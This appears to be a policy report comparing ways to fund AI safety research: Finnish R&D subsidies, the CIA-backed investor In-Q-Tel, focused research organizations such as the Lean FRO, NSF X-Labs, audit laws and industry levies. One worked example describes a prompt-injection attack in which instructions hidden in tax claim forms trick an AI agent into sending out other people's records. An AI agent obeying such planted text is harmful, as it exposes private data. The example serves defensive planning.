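To get round this, Takalo and colleagues modelled the choices of both sides. They matched every application to Tekes from January 2000 to June 2002 with records of 10,944 companies that might have applied. Counting only each company's first application left 915, of which Tekes accepted 722. In the model, a company decides whether applying is worth the trouble, Tekes chooses what share of the cost to pay, and the company then decides how much to spend. If it would spend R₀ without help and Tekes pays a share s, total spending on the project is:

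R = R₀ / (1 − s)

If a company would spend €200,000 on research by itself, a Tekes subsidy at the average rate of 32% of a successful applicant's costs would raise the total to about €294,000. Tekes would pay €94,000 and the company would still pay €200,000, so each euro of subsidy would add a euro of research. The economists assumed this one-for-one relationship in their model, although they tested it against their data and could not reject it. They relied on the budgets in companies' applications because they had no data on actual spending.

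*Estimating the benefits of targeted R&D subsidies*, published in 2013, puts the return on Tekes's subsidies at 30% to 50%, as did an earlier version of the paper. This estimate includes the benefits to everyone other than the funded company. The paper infers those benefits from Tekes's own decisions, assuming that its officials were trying to maximise the welfare of society. If officials overrated the projects they liked, the estimate is too high. Tekes also helped to pay for the study.

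Even on these favourable assumptions, outsiders gained less than the funded companies did. That matters for safety work, where nearly all the benefit should go to outsiders. In later work, Toivanen, Takalo and Tanayama (2021) used a model that allowed for companies that do no research and for difficulty in raising finance, and found that subsidies still increased R&D but did not improve welfare.

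Einiö (2014), in *R&D subsidies and company performance*, used a method that does not depend on what officials were trying to achieve. EU rules sent extra regional funding to thinly populated areas, so some Finnish companies had a better chance of support for reasons unrelated to their quality. Einiö used this difference to isolate the effect of the support, and found that it raised companies' R&D, employment and sales, while productivity gains took years to appear. This is probably the more convincing evidence of cause and effect, but it comes from companies in sparsely populated regions, and most Finnish R&D takes place in the south, around the capital.

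Other evaluations also find more research but little sign of higher productivity. ETLA's *Evaluation of Tekes R&D Funding for the European Commission* (2020) examined companies whose projects ended between 2010 and 2014. Subsidies raised their R&D intensity for up to eight years and their number of research jobs for up to six, but labour productivity did not improve. Karhunen and Huovari's *R&D subsidies and productivity in SMEs* (2015) compared subsidised companies with similar unsubsidised ones. It found no significant productivity gain over five years, and annual productivity growth was 2% to 4% lower in the first year or two, but the subsidised companies hired more people and survived longer.

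A funder of safety research would mind the productivity results less than a finance ministry does, because the funder wants the research itself. More worryingly, ETLA found no benefit to other companies from hiring former employees of subsidised ones. But an open testing method would spread mainly through publication, which that measure would not capture.

### Why work without a return does not qualify

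The equation for R also shows the weakness of paying a share of costs. The subsidy multiplies what a company would have spent anyway, so it has no effect on a company that would have spent nothing. At the highest grant rate of 60%, the multiplier is 2.5, so a company willing to put €20,000 of its own money into an open testing method would do €50,000 of work.

The testing method discussed earlier has the same problem, because it costs £10m and its maker could capture only £2.5m of its value. With a 60% grant, the maker would pay £4m and lose £1.5m. The state would have to cover 75% of the cost for the maker to break even, and the full cost for a team that captured nothing.

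A company willing to accept the loss would still have to meet Business Finland's other conditions. The agency expects the project to give the company an advantage in international markets, and the company must have the means to exploit the results commercially. According to the grants database Granted AI, a Business Finland call for AI projects also required a clear and significant effect on the company's exports. Work without a return would easily pass the additionality test, since no company would do it unaided, but the lack of a return would also make it fail the commercial conditions.

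Officials would find it hard to make exceptions, because the ministry judges the agency by growth. Their agreement sets a target for companies seeking growth abroad, whose turnover, exports and staff should each grow ten percentage points more than the general trend over three years. A free method that made AI safer in every country would not count towards this target.

Safety products that sell would fit Business Finland well. A Finnish company with software like Gray Swan's could describe a growing export market and a difficult technical problem, and funding might help it start earlier or take a bigger risk. But this is also the safety work that venture capitalists are most willing to fund.

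### Routes through universities and public buyers

The easiest way to avoid the commercial conditions is to fund universities and research institutes, which do not need to make a profit. According to Business Finland (2025), the government's budget proposal for 2026 included €236m for public research.

Much of this funding still gives companies a say. Hanken's *Business Finland opens Co-Research funding for research organisations* (2024) describes a grant open to any subject that required each project to have at least three companies in its steering group. The companies did not have to contribute money, but reviewers considered contributions and looked for at least 10% of the cost. Business Finland normally pays 60% of the cost of a Co-Research project, or 70% if it involves close international cooperation, according to ArcticToday.

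An evaluation project could meet these terms. A university might recruit a bank, a telecoms operator and a maker of hospital software, all of which need to know whether an AI system is safe to use. They would benefit from a reliable test even if competitors could use it too. But the call's stated aim was to increase business and exports among smaller companies, and the steering group would prefer tests for the products its members use. It would have much less reason to support theoretical work on supervising systems more capable than people.

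That work might have a better chance under Business Finland's Rise to Challenge scheme. The University of Oulu's *From research to growth and impactful solutions* describes it as support for ambitious, long-term research on any subject. Business Finland still wants companies to use the results eventually, but a theorist could at least argue that AI developers will one day need them. Of the agency's current schemes, this one would need the least change to fund alignment research.

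Joint programmes, in which agencies from several countries fund one project, are appealing when the benefits cross borders, but they may still carry national conditions. *Finland*, the guide for Finnish applicants to one European materials research programme, requires a team to include at least three companies, two of them Finnish. A safety programme that copied this rule would exclude a group made up only of universities and non-profit laboratories.

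Public procurement avoids the problem of returns more completely, because the government becomes the customer. Business Finland's *Funding services* lists innovative public procurement among the areas it supports. A health authority could pay a team to develop a way of testing an AI system it wanted to use, and the contract could require the team to publish the method. The team would earn its fee without having to find an export market. This would work best for evaluation, where a buyer can specify what a test must detect. But a health authority has no need to test whether a model can help someone attack a power grid. The buyer of such tests would have to be a body responsible for national security or for AI safety as a whole, with a large enough budget to pay for them.

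## The case for a government-backed investor: In-Q-Tel

In 1999 the CIA paid for the creation of In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in start-ups whose products could help intelligence agencies. This gave the CIA a new way to act as an early buyer of technology. Companies in Silicon Valley had overtaken it in computing, and many small ones did not want to deal with government procurement rules. According to Business Executives for National Security's *Accelerating the Acquisition and Implementation of New Technologies for Intelligence* (2001), CIA officials considered the DARPA model but thought it too slow for commercial software. They also wanted to use the best of what companies were already making, whereas DARPA wanted technology that was ahead of anything else in the world. In-Q-Tel's founders copied the strategic investment groups at Intel, Motorola and Disney, according to slides by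 the lawyer Jeffrey Smith (2014).

In-Q-Tel is legally independent of the CIA but works under a charter and annual contracts with it. In-Q-Tel now lists more than a dozen US government partners, as well as the British and Australian intelligence communities. German (2025) reports in *Meet the CIA-backed venture fund behind Palantir, Anduril* that it has helped launch more than 800 companies. One of them, Keyhole, made the mapping software that became Google Earth.

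In-Q-Tel usually buys a small stake in a company and pays it to adapt its product for an agency. These combined deals are typically worth $500,000 to $3m, while deals for shares alone are worth $250,000 to $500,000. In both cases In-Q-Tel gets an observer on the company's board but not control. Siviq's *In Q Tel Inc*, a copy of In-Q-Tel's tax filing for the year to March 2025, lists its largest payments for technology development, which range from about $0.9m to $1.3m.

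### From an agency's need to a pilot

To draw up In-Q-Tel's first list of problems, a small CIA office called the In-Q-Tel Interface Center asked the agency's 80 or more offices what they needed and interviewed about 100 experts. It received some 500 suggestions, reduced them to 30 or 40 problems, and then cut the list again. Staff rewrote secret problems so that outsiders could work on them, and dropped those they could not disguise. The final list became part of In-Q-Tel's contract. One early list included a method for evaluating security, so an agency can use this process to request tests as well as products.

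In-Q-Tel then looks for companies. *The CIA's In-Q-Tel Model* (Molzahn, 2003) reports that In-Q-Tel received about 600 business plans annually in its first years and funded about ten. It now examines about 1,000 companies a year, and its staff find many of them by reading the trade press and making cold calls. The staff check the technology before the business. One chief executive recalled that people with PhDs had sat in his office for two or three months, asking questions that no commercial customer had asked.

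In 2001, In-Q-Tel required a company to meet a need on the CIA's list and have the potential to earn a return. It preferred problems that the agency would not otherwise solve in a reasonable time, and companies that other venture funds had already backed. Its trustees had to approve any investment above $250,000, and the CIA could comment but had no veto.

The contract sets out what the company must deliver. In-Q-Tel tests the prototype outside the agency, in conditions that imitate the users' work. For one group of products, it built a copy of a CIA workspace with the same type and amount of data that an officer would handle. It can also stop a project that is going badly, which in one early case saved two-thirds of the contract's value.

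If the prototype works, In-Q-Tel and the company install it in the agency on a small scale, and later the intended users try it. These pilots usually lasted 12 to 18 months in Molzahn's time. The CIA paid for them from a special fund, so an office could try something new without spending its own budget. An office that wanted to keep the product needed a separate purchase contract, and the CIA gave In-Q-Tel's companies no preference over competitors.

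### Public money and private money

In-Q-Tel's tax filings show how its income has changed. ProPublica's *In Q Tel Inc* collects them up to March 2024, and the last row comes from Siviq's copy.

| Year to March | Contributions and grants | Total revenue | Expenses | Total assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $116m | $324m | $107m | $928m |
| 2022 | $99m | $166m | $116m | $1,033m |
| 2023 | $124m | $184m | $118m | $1,028m |
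| 2024 | $103m | $108m | $142m | $998m |
| 2025 | $114m | $132m | $134m | $981m |

Government provided all the contributions In-Q-Tel received in the latest year. Most of the variation in its revenue comes from the programme services line, which fell from $202m in 2021 to minus $9m in 2024. The negative figure suggests this line mainly records investment gains and losses. The CIA once hoped a big success would make In-Q-Tel self-sustaining, but after 26 years it still depends on public money, despite large reserves. A safety investor that relied on its own profits would be exposed to AI share prices, as many private donors are.

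The model also needs a lot of staff. In-Q-Tel reported 206 employees in its latest filing, and their pay and benefits cost $69m, about half of its expenses, which exclude the shares it buys. Its chief executive received nearly $4m. Business Finland spends far less on administration, but its specialists do not spend months examining a company. A safety investor would need experts like In-Q-Tel's, who are scarce, but it could pay them more than a government department can.

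The ratio of private to public money is harder to interpret. By March 2001, In-Q-Tel had attracted $2.15 of outside money for each dollar it spent on shares and development. It now says that private venture funds usually invest about $40 in a company for each dollar of its own, which would make its share about 2.4% of the combined sum. Some investors do follow its lead. A managing director at the venture firm General Catalyst told German that his firm had taken note of In-Q-Tel's early choices and had invested alongside it several times. But the $40 figure is a poor measure of how much private investment In-Q-Tel brings about, because In-Q-Tel also looks for companies that other funds have already backed, and their money counts towards the ratio even if In-Q-Tel played no part in attracting it.

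### What the 2001 review found

Congress ordered an independent review of In-Q-Tel in its first years, and the CIA chose Business Executives for National Security, a non-profit group of business leaders, to do it. A panel of 30 executives, many from venture capital and investment banking, spent six months on the review and drew on more than 100 interviews. Government Executive's *CIA startup technology firm gets cautious thumbs-up* (2001) reported that In-Q-Tel had received about $81m from the agency by June 2001.

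They concluded that In-Q-Tel's business model made sense, that its progress was impressive for a two-year-old venture, and that the potential benefit to the CIA outweighed the risk. In-Q-Tel had considered more than 750 proposals and signed 23 contracts. Five technologies were ready for use or demonstration, and three had reached the pilot stage. Some of the companies would not have considered an ordinary government contract.

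The panel found more fault with the CIA than with In-Q-Tel. New software for the agency's classified network had to pass up to six review boards and 136 procedural steps. Many officers learned about In-Q-Tel from the press, and some managers resented its budget as a tax on their own. In one case In-Q-Tel invested before anyone had found a user, and the user found later did not want the product. The panel recommended finding a user before investing. It also wanted In-Q-Tel to serve only the CIA until it had proved itself there, and advised other agencies to make their own case before copying it.

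The panel said it was too soon to judge In-Q-Tel's ultimate success. Counts of contracts and pilots show that In-Q-Tel could find companies and make deals, but not whether intelligence work improved. In-Q-Tel, the CIA and Congress had not agreed on how to measure that. The criticism of the CIA may be more useful to anyone planning a similar investor for AI safety, because it suggests that finding a good product is easier than getting a large organisation to adopt it.

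### A first customer for testing and monitoring tools

Governments need tools to test AI models and to monitor the AI agents their staff use. A startup that makes these tools may struggle to find a customer willing to try an unfinished version. An investor on In-Q-Tel's model could introduce the startup to an agency, pay for the changes the agency needs, and arrange a pilot.

German describes how this can help. Altaeros, a company backed by In-Q-Tel, made a blimp that could carry communications equipment without a ground crew. It tore apart during a demonstration for the agency that wanted it. The agency suggested buying stronger fabric from a US military supplier, and the next version worked. An AI testing company might need similar help, such as realistic examples of the attacks an agency faces, which the company could not get from published research.

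In-Q-Tel also accepts markets that are too small for an ordinary venture fund. Bounce Imaging, which makes a throwable camera that shows police and soldiers what is inside a room, had about ten employees and $1m in annual sales when In-Q-Tel invested in 2018. By 2025 it had tripled its staff and expected sales of $15m. This is one company's account, and reporters tend to hear about the successes, but a business of that size could do valuable safety work. The £10m testing method discussed earlier might also attract an investor that mainly wanted the test itself, even if the return was too low for a venture fund.

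Private investors would be least likely to follow in these cases. In-Q-Tel argues that it backs companies too small to interest venture funds, and also that venture funds invest $40 for every dollar it invests. Both claims may be true across its portfolio, but they are unlikely to be true of the same company. A government that backed niche safety tools should expect to pay a much larger share of the cost than In-Q-Tel does.

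Setting up such an investor might also require new legal powers. The Central Intelligence Agency Act of 1949 lets the CIA spend money outside the usual procurement rules, and the 2001 panel warned that other agencies might need legislation to set up something similar. In Britain, ARIA already has the power to invest, and AISI would be its most natural first customer.

### Two projects taken through the steps

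Suppose a tax authority wants AI agents to process claims, but fears that someone will hide an instruction in a claim form and trick an agent into sending out other people's records. Officials describe the problem without revealing how their systems work. The investor finds a start-up that sells monitoring software to banks, which face the same danger and can sustain the company as customers outside government. It invests £1.5m, of which £300,000 buys shares and £1.2m pays for a version that runs entirely on the authority's own computers. Private funds invest a further £8m.

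The company tests the new version on invented claims, some with hidden instructions. It catches 95% of the attacks but also blocks 2% of honest claims. At 10,000 honest claims a day, that would mean 200 false alarms, so the company has to improve it before a pilot. One tax office then uses it for a year, and the authority holds a competition to buy a permanent system. This works because there is a product to adapt and a company to maintain it. But banks already pay for such software and venture funds already back its makers, so public money might add only the government version.

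Suppose AISI wants to know how a person could check the work of an AI system more capable than any human. This fits easily on a list of needs, and the investor soon finds the right people, perhaps three mathematicians at a university. They have no company to buy shares in and expect no customers. The investor could pay for their research, since In-Q-Tel can work with universities, but this would be an ordinary research contract, and no private fund would add to it. Even if the mathematicians succeeded, their proof might apply only to an idealised system, leaving AISI with nothing to pilot. The investor's skill in judging markets and negotiating for shares would be wasted.

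An open testing method falls between these two examples. Its makers could set up a company to run the test for paying clients, and the investor could back it. If the method itself were free, though, competitors could offer the same service, so the investor would have a reason to prefer secrecy. In-Q-Tel's early contracts illustrate this pressure. They were supposed to secure rights for the whole government, but software companies objected, so In-Q-Tel and the CIA created a narrower licence for the CIA alone. The agency also waived patent rights in nine cases. These concessions made sense for a buyer that wanted a working product, but a funder of open methods would need a promise to publish.

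A Business Executives for National Security panel reported in 2001 that In-Q-Tel put part of its employees' pay into a fund that invested alongside it, but only in deals with potential commercial value. The panel gave a contract to develop testing criteria as an example of a deal that did not qualify. In-Q-Tel could still sign such a contract, but its staff had no financial stake in the outcome. Its accounts still show little spending on work that cannot be sold. Its grants to other organisations came to $105,000 in the year to March 2025, less than 0.1% of its expenses.

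### Investors who already back safety companies

In-Q-Tel invests in AI, among other fields. It keeps some of its investments secret and does not disclose the total it has invested, so outsiders cannot tell what share goes to AI testing and security.

Britain has tried a looser version of mission-led investment. AISI's Alignment Project, launched in July 2025, offered private venture capital for commercial alignment products alongside grants and computing power. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* named Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund, two backers of new safety ventures, among the project's supporters. The project offered up to £5m in cloud computing credits, but the announcement gave no figure for venture investment. The state's role was to bring investors and researchers together. In-Q-Tel does this too, but also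 invests public money and finds an agency to try the product, whereas the British announcement did not promise start-ups a pilot or a contract.

Some investors interested in safety already act alone, as Jaan Tallinn did with Sequent and Anthropic did with Goodfire. Their money may be enough for a company with a useful test and a small market, but they still need the company to earn enough to survive. An investor who expected to lose everything would do better to make a grant, because the researchers could then publish their results without a business to protect.

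## The case for focused research organizations

A focused research organization (FRO) is a non-profit that employs a full-time team for about five years to build and release one tool, dataset or method. It has no investors to repay, so it could do safety work that would never earn money, but it still needs funding. Philanthropists have provided most of this so far, but an innovation agency could do the same.

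Adam Marblestone and a co-author published the first blueprint for focused research organizations (FROs) in 2020, according to *Team Science needs Teamwork*, an interview with Marblestone from the Federation of American Scientists, a US think tank. The think tank has also published the argument for FROs, which is that universities discourage systematic teamwork by rewarding individual credit, while companies encourage teamwork but have little reason to produce public goods. The proposed remedy was for the US government to fund independent teams that would work like start-ups but answer to their funders, not to shareholders. Marblestone now leads Convergent Research, a non-profit that has started FROs since 2021.

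### What universities and start-ups leave undone

Suppose researchers need realistic computer networks to test whether AI agents can carry out cyberattacks. Most of the work is engineering. Someone has to build the networks, fix faults, write instructions and help other laboratories get the same results. A university group relies heavily on students and junior researchers, who need publications to get their next job, and it can rarely match software companies' salaries. A start-up can hire the engineers, but its investors will expect it to charge for the networks or keep them secret.

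Convergent Research's *Get involved* describes the same two signs that a project needs an FRO: many engineers on industry wages and a lot of work that nobody can publish. Convergent thinks a university or start-up should do the project if it could do so without badly distorting the project's purpose. This resembles Business Finland's additionality test, but without the requirement to sell something afterwards.

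An ARPA programme can also pay for engineering that has no market. Its manager typically divides the money among teams that stay in their own universities and companies, such as the ten teams sharing $30m in the earlier example. An FRO could spend about as much on a single team. Funding a single team is a poor choice if nobody knows which approach will work, because ten teams can try ten approaches. It makes more sense when researchers broadly agree on what to build and the main obstacle is that no one has enough engineers.

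### How Convergent Research starts an FRO

Convergent first looks for bottlenecks that hold back a whole field. It runs workshops and competitions, talks to leading scientists and accepts ideas from anyone. A workshop and the paper that comes out of it cost about $60,000.

A founder sends Convergent a proposal of a few pages. Convergent's staff consult specialists, question the founder and check whether any donor in their network might be interested. If one is, they help the founder write a much longer plan that sets technical milestones and explains how the results will reach users. Outside experts review the plan, paying much attention to how researchers would use the product. The 2001 review of In-Q-Tel recommended a similar check.

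Convergent also considers whether a project could do harm, and has ruled out three or four for that reason. AI safety projects would need this check too, since a detailed test of whether a model can help make a weapon may contain useful information about making one.

To fund an FRO, Convergent looks for a main donor willing to give at least $10m, rather than using its own funds. Others can join with $1m or more. Donors can make their gifts depend on the team's progress, or pay the founders to test the riskiest parts of the plan before the FRO starts. Experts can improve a proposal, but it proceeds only if a rich donor likes it. This is a different way of choosing projects from peer review, and not obviously a better one. An agency acting as the main donor could start projects that no philanthropist wants to fund.

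According to its *About us* page, Convergent Research has raised almost $400m from more than 30 funders and launched almost a dozen FROs. Split evenly among 11 FROs, that would be about $36m each. The true average is probably lower, since gifts to Convergent also pay for its own staff and workshops. The Federation of American Scientists reported that in one earlier round, donors committed $50m to launch two FROs.

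Convergent's funders include Coefficient Giving, the OpenAI Foundation and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, all large donors to AI safety. A safety FRO might therefore find supporters quickly, but its funding might still depend on AI share prices. Convergent is also funded by the Wellcome Trust and the Sloan Foundation, whose wealth comes from older sources.

In its later years, an FRO concentrates on getting people to use what it has made. It may release data and software, train researchers, or hand its work to a larger project. It can also license technology to companies, or create a new company or non-profit to maintain the technology. Whichever route it takes, academics and non-profits can still use the work for research for free. The staff then look for other jobs, and Convergent expects them to be in demand as experts in the field they helped create. Software soon stops working if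 nobody maintains it after that, though a dataset may need little care.

### The Lean FRO

Lean is free software that checks mathematical proofs. A person or an AI system writes a proof in Lean's programming language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Engineers can use the same method to prove that software meets its specification, much as the HACMS teams did with other tools. Leonardo de Moura created Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013.

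By 2021, Lean had helped to verify a long and subtle proof by the mathematician Peter Scholze, but the software still needed a lot of engineering. The Sloan Foundation's grant record, *Convergent Research* (2023), explains that academic incentives suit such work badly, as the foundation had learned years before. In July 2023, de Moura and Sebastian Ullrich founded the Lean FRO under Convergent. Lean FRO's *Mission* (2023) set out a five-year plan to help Lean handle larger projects, make it easier to use, automate more of each proof and make it self-sustaining.

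Donors have disclosed part of the Lean FRO's funding. Sloan gave $1.97m. In July 2025, Alex Gerko, the founder of the trading firm XTX Markets, gave $5m, and another $5m to Mathlib, a library of mathematics that volunteers had written in Lean, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko*. Harmonic, a start-up whose AI model uses Lean to check its answers, announced a $300,000 gift in *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO*. In July 2026 Amazon announced the largest gift in the FRO's history without stating the amount. It must have been more than Gerko's $5m, so these four gifts to the FRO come to over $12m. The full budget will be higher, because the FRO has had other donors, including the Simons Foundation. DARPA spent about twice that $12m on HACMS in a single year.

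The team has been productive. *The State of Lean* (de Moura, 2026) reports 20 members, 25 releases and more than 7,500 changes to the main software. In August 2025 the team shipped a new compiler and grind, a tool that completes routine parts of a proof. Grind records known facts, works out what follows from them, and passes each new fact to several specialised solvers that share the same record. It also produces an ordinary Lean proof that the kernel can check, so users do not have to trust grind itself.

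Use of Lean has grown even faster than the software. Lean FRO's *About* records more than 100,000 installations of its main editing tool by September 2025. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used Lean to reach silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and in September 2026 Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Lean project also lists computer-checked results on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, from OpenAI and from mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster.

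The FRO was not responsible for all of this. Lean was ten years old when the FRO began, volunteers had been building Mathlib since 2017, and AlphaProof's result came only a year after the FRO's launch. AI companies needed a reliable way to check proofs and might have paid for the engineering themselves. But each company would have had a reason to build tools for its own models, while the FRO maintained one version of Lean for everybody. Lean is therefore good evidence that an FRO can produce a widely used public good, although nobody knows how much Lean's users would have achieved without the FRO.

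#### From mathematics to AI agents

Lean already has a use in AI safety. Amazon sells a service that limits what AI agents can do, and uses Lean to prove that the language for writing those limits works correctly. In Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*, Amazon's Byron Cook and Shawn Bice say the company wanted an independent non-profit to develop Lean because customers, auditors and regulators can inspect open tools, and because outside contributions make the tools more useful to Amazon.

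As with HACMS, a proof covers only what someone thought to specify, so Cook goes too far when he argues that it gives certainty that a system cannot misbehave. Cook himself worries most about agents whose rules accidentally allow something harmful, and checking the rules against further requirements can expose some of those gaps.

#### A five-year life in a fast-moving field

Convergent Research's *About FROs* describes teams that pursue milestones set in advance. The Lean FRO has had to loosen this arrangement. With its plan for September 2026 to February 2027, it is switching from annual plans to six-month ones because the field changes too quickly (Lean FRO, 2026). It also declined to build tools for finding faults in code, since AI agents were becoming good at this. A safety FRO would face the same problem, and a funder that held it to five-year-old targets could pay for a product nobody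 needs.

The plan also reflects how much more people now rely on Lean's answers. After a post-mortem on a problem a user reported, the team is adding safeguards to the kernel. It wants every user to recheck proofs routinely, including with independently written checkers. One of its AI projects, Palomar, is a public register of verified results that records exactly what each proof established.

The Lean FRO is still in its first term and has until August 2028 to become self-sustaining and turn into a permanent Lean Foundation. Its early donors were mostly philanthropists, but future money may come from companies such as Amazon and Harmonic, which already donate and have their own reason to do so because their products depend on Lean. Amazon also has a close connection to Lean through de Moura, who works for the company and leads the FRO's technical work.

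A safety FRO might find it harder to persuade its users to take over the cost. Amazon gains when Lean improves, but an AI company may gain little from a better test that shows its newest model is dangerous. Governments would be more natural long-term funders of such a test, and before the FRO begins, an agency could agree to take the test over.

### Public money so far

The largest public scheme for organisations of this kind is the X-Labs initiative of the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's basic research. The NSF launched it in May 2026 and intends to invest $1.5bn over the next decade. According to AIP, a federation of physics societies, Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, had proposed 25 federally funded "X-Labs" in August 2025. They would apply AI to science, and each would receive $10m to $50m a year for seven years. That December,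 the NSF asked for comments on a similar plan called Tech Labs, which it later renamed X-Labs.

Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *NSF’s $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility, but leaves key questions unanswered*, sets out the stages.

| Stage | Length | Money for each team |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 0: form a team and write a plan | 9 months | Up to $1.5m |
| Phase 1: carry out the project | 2 to 3 years | $10m to $50m a year |
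| Phase 2: continue it | 2 to 3 years | $10m to $50m a year |

NSF decides after each of the first two phases which teams continue. A team that completed all three would receive between about $40m and $300m. The $1.5bn would support about five teams at the highest amount or 36 at the lowest, before counting money for teams that drop out. NSF had hoped to choose teams in the first half of 2026, but Phase 0 was due to start only in December, and in November NSF's page for the initiative listed no awards.

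When the first applications were due, NSF had still not written the criteria for passing from Phase 0 to Phase 1, and it had answered most questions about ownership of inventions by telling teams to propose their own terms. One firm rule that could matter for AI research bars citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, including dual citizens, from senior roles. R&D World's *NSF bets $1.5B on X-Labs initiative to fund generational breakthrough* reported that, as the scheme began, NSF faced a proposed budget cut of more than half.

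Like FROs, X-Labs have full-time teams, independence and milestones, but NSF wants them to go beyond papers and datasets and develop "commercially viable platforms ready for private investment". A free test for dangerous AI would fit poorly, for much the same reason as at Business Finland. The first five topics cover scientific instruments, quantum systems, biology, the physical limits of computing, and AI for physical systems. A team that tested AI-controlled robots might qualify under the last topic if it also had something to sell. In September, NSF asked for ideas for further topics, so safety researchers could still propose one.

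British support has been smaller. UIDP, a US body that promotes cooperation between universities and companies, describes Bind as Britain's first FRO. Government and private donors fund its work on how drugs bind to proteins involved in cancer and dementia. ARIA has also paid Convergent Research to run a residency in which founders develop proposals and present them to a panel of funders. In its *Call for Focused Research Organizations*, Convergent expected the residency to lead to one or two British FROs launching in early 2026. Each idea had to fall within one of ARIA's chosen broad areas of work. ARIA already has an AI safety programme, so a team building verification software could plausibly have met this condition.

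The residency shows how an FRO could fit inside an innovation agency. A programme manager could spread small grants among several teams while the right approach is uncertain, then put most of the money into one FRO once the remaining work is mainly engineering. The agency would have to accept that a single failure could cost it tens of millions of dollars.

### Which safety projects would fit

Convergent warns applicants against proposing to put 20 excellent researchers in one building and let each pursue their own ideas. It is also wary of proposals to tackle the biggest intellectual problem in a field directly. Much alignment theory would fit one or both descriptions. Nobody can say what its finished product would be, and most theorists do not need a large team of engineers.

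An FRO could still help theorists by writing the field's main definitions and theorems in Lean, along with a list of open questions. AI systems could then search for proofs, and anyone could check the results. The project would have a clear end, but it would not settle whether a formal definition of reliable behaviour matches what people want, which may be the hardest part of the theory.

Verification software fits the FRO model best, as Lean shows, because it needs years of engineering and becomes more useful as more people adopt it. But private investors are already funding products built on Lean. Pramaana Labs, a start-up that uses Lean to verify software, launched in June 2026 with $27m from Khosla Ventures. A new FRO would add most by making free tools that all such companies need, rather than competing with them.

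Shared evaluation infrastructure also suits an FRO. The £10m (about $13m) budget for the testing method discussed earlier would meet Convergent's minimum for a main donor. In the first year, the team might build 100 test tasks and the software to run them. By the end of the second year, two outside laboratories would have to get matching results on the same model. Later milestones could include cutting the cost of each run or getting several developers and government testers to use the method.

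Open release causes a problem here that it doesn't cause for Lean. If developers can see the test tasks, a model may learn the answers during training, and its score will then be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. The FRO could publish its software and methods but give the tasks only to trusted testers. Even secret tasks become too easy as models improve, so someone would have to keep writing harder ones after the FRO closed. AISI or CAISI could do this if it had a budget for it.

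An FRO could develop and document a free set of tools for inspecting the inside of AI models. But Goodfire has already raised large sums for interpretability, so Convergent's rule would limit an FRO to the parts that Goodfire had no reason to give away. Outside researchers also need access to a model's internal workings, and they depend on developers for this unless the model has been released in full.

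Convergent Research accepts ideas at any time but does not share proposals without the founder's permission, so outsiders cannot tell how many have concerned AI safety. Its *Announcing our new collaboration with ARIA as an Activation Partner* named seven FROs, most of them in biology. The Lean FRO is the closest of the seven to safety work.

Safety non-profits already do part of an FRO's job. Redwood Research and FAR.AI have full-time staff and no shareholders, and each now has funding comparable to an FRO's. They also have no planned closing date, which can be an advantage. Redwood was available to help analyse the Hugging Face breach in 2026, whereas an FRO that had finished its product the year before would have disbanded.

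An FRO would be more useful for work that a research group tends to neglect once it has answered the interesting questions. Researchers who have shown that a test works may want to move on, but other laboratories still need software that installs easily and someone to repair it. An agency could get some of this work done without creating a new organisation by paying an existing non-profit to assign a separate team to one product for several years, with milestones and a promise to release it. This would be quicker than finding founders and setting up an FRO, and Convergent itself recommends using an existing institution where one can do the work. The main risk is that the non-profit would move its best engineers to something more urgent, so the contract would have to require it to keep them on the project.

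## The case against relying on public agencies

Each of these models would make taxpayers pay for AI safety research, and some critics think others should pay instead. They argue that AI companies will fund the research anyway, that governments should make them fund it, or that private donors are better at funding it. Others doubt that governments choose projects well or support them for long enough. Some also fear that safety research speeds up AI development.

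### Demand from customers and audit laws

Companies that use AI already buy testing and monitoring products, and the law will soon require some AI developers to buy audits. Illinois passed its frontier AI law in 2026, after California and New York, and was the first US state to require independent audits. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule covers developers with annual revenue above $500m that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. From January 2028, these developers must hire an auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result.

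This market could grow. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the three states' laws are nearly identical in most respects, and that OpenAI has endorsed their shared approach as the basis of a national standard. Illinois would accept compliance with an equivalent federal law instead of its own audit rule only if that law also required independent audits.

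However, the law creates more demand for auditors than for research. An auditor checks whether a developer has met its duties under the law, including following the safety framework it wrote for itself. Much of this work is reading records, interviewing staff and examining test results, and a developer can pass without anyone inventing a better test. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* quotes the requirement that audits be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". AI auditors are still working out such standards, which accountants have had for decades. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, the technology trade group CCIA argued that no credible system of independent auditors yet existed. CCIA represents large technology companies, which have an interest in lighter rules, but its argument also suggests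 that someone needs to develop auditing methods before 2028.

Audit fees might not cover that development. Suppose ten developers each pay £2m a year and the auditors spend 5% of their income on new methods. That would provide £1m a year, so the £10m testing method discussed earlier would take ten years to fund even if every auditor contributed. Each auditor would also prefer to keep its best methods from competitors. Theoretical alignment research would get nothing, because no audit requires it.

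Audit laws make public funding for evaluation more useful, but they do not replace it. With such a law in place, a new test would have professional users who need it every year, which would solve part of the problem that slowed the adoption of DARPA's HACMS tools.

### Making AI companies bear the cost

If customers won't pay for basic methods, governments could charge the companies that create the risk. The US nuclear industry already pays for most of its own regulation. The Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026) puts the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's requested budget for 2027 at $892m, with industry fees covering an estimated $756m, or 85%. Illinois has adopted the same principle on a small scale by requiring large AI developers to share the administrative costs of the state agency that oversees them.

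If a group of AI companies had combined revenue of £50bn, a 0.1% levy on that revenue would raise £50m a year, well above the total size of AISI's Alignment Project. The companies whose products make the research necessary would pay it, at no direct cost to taxpayers.

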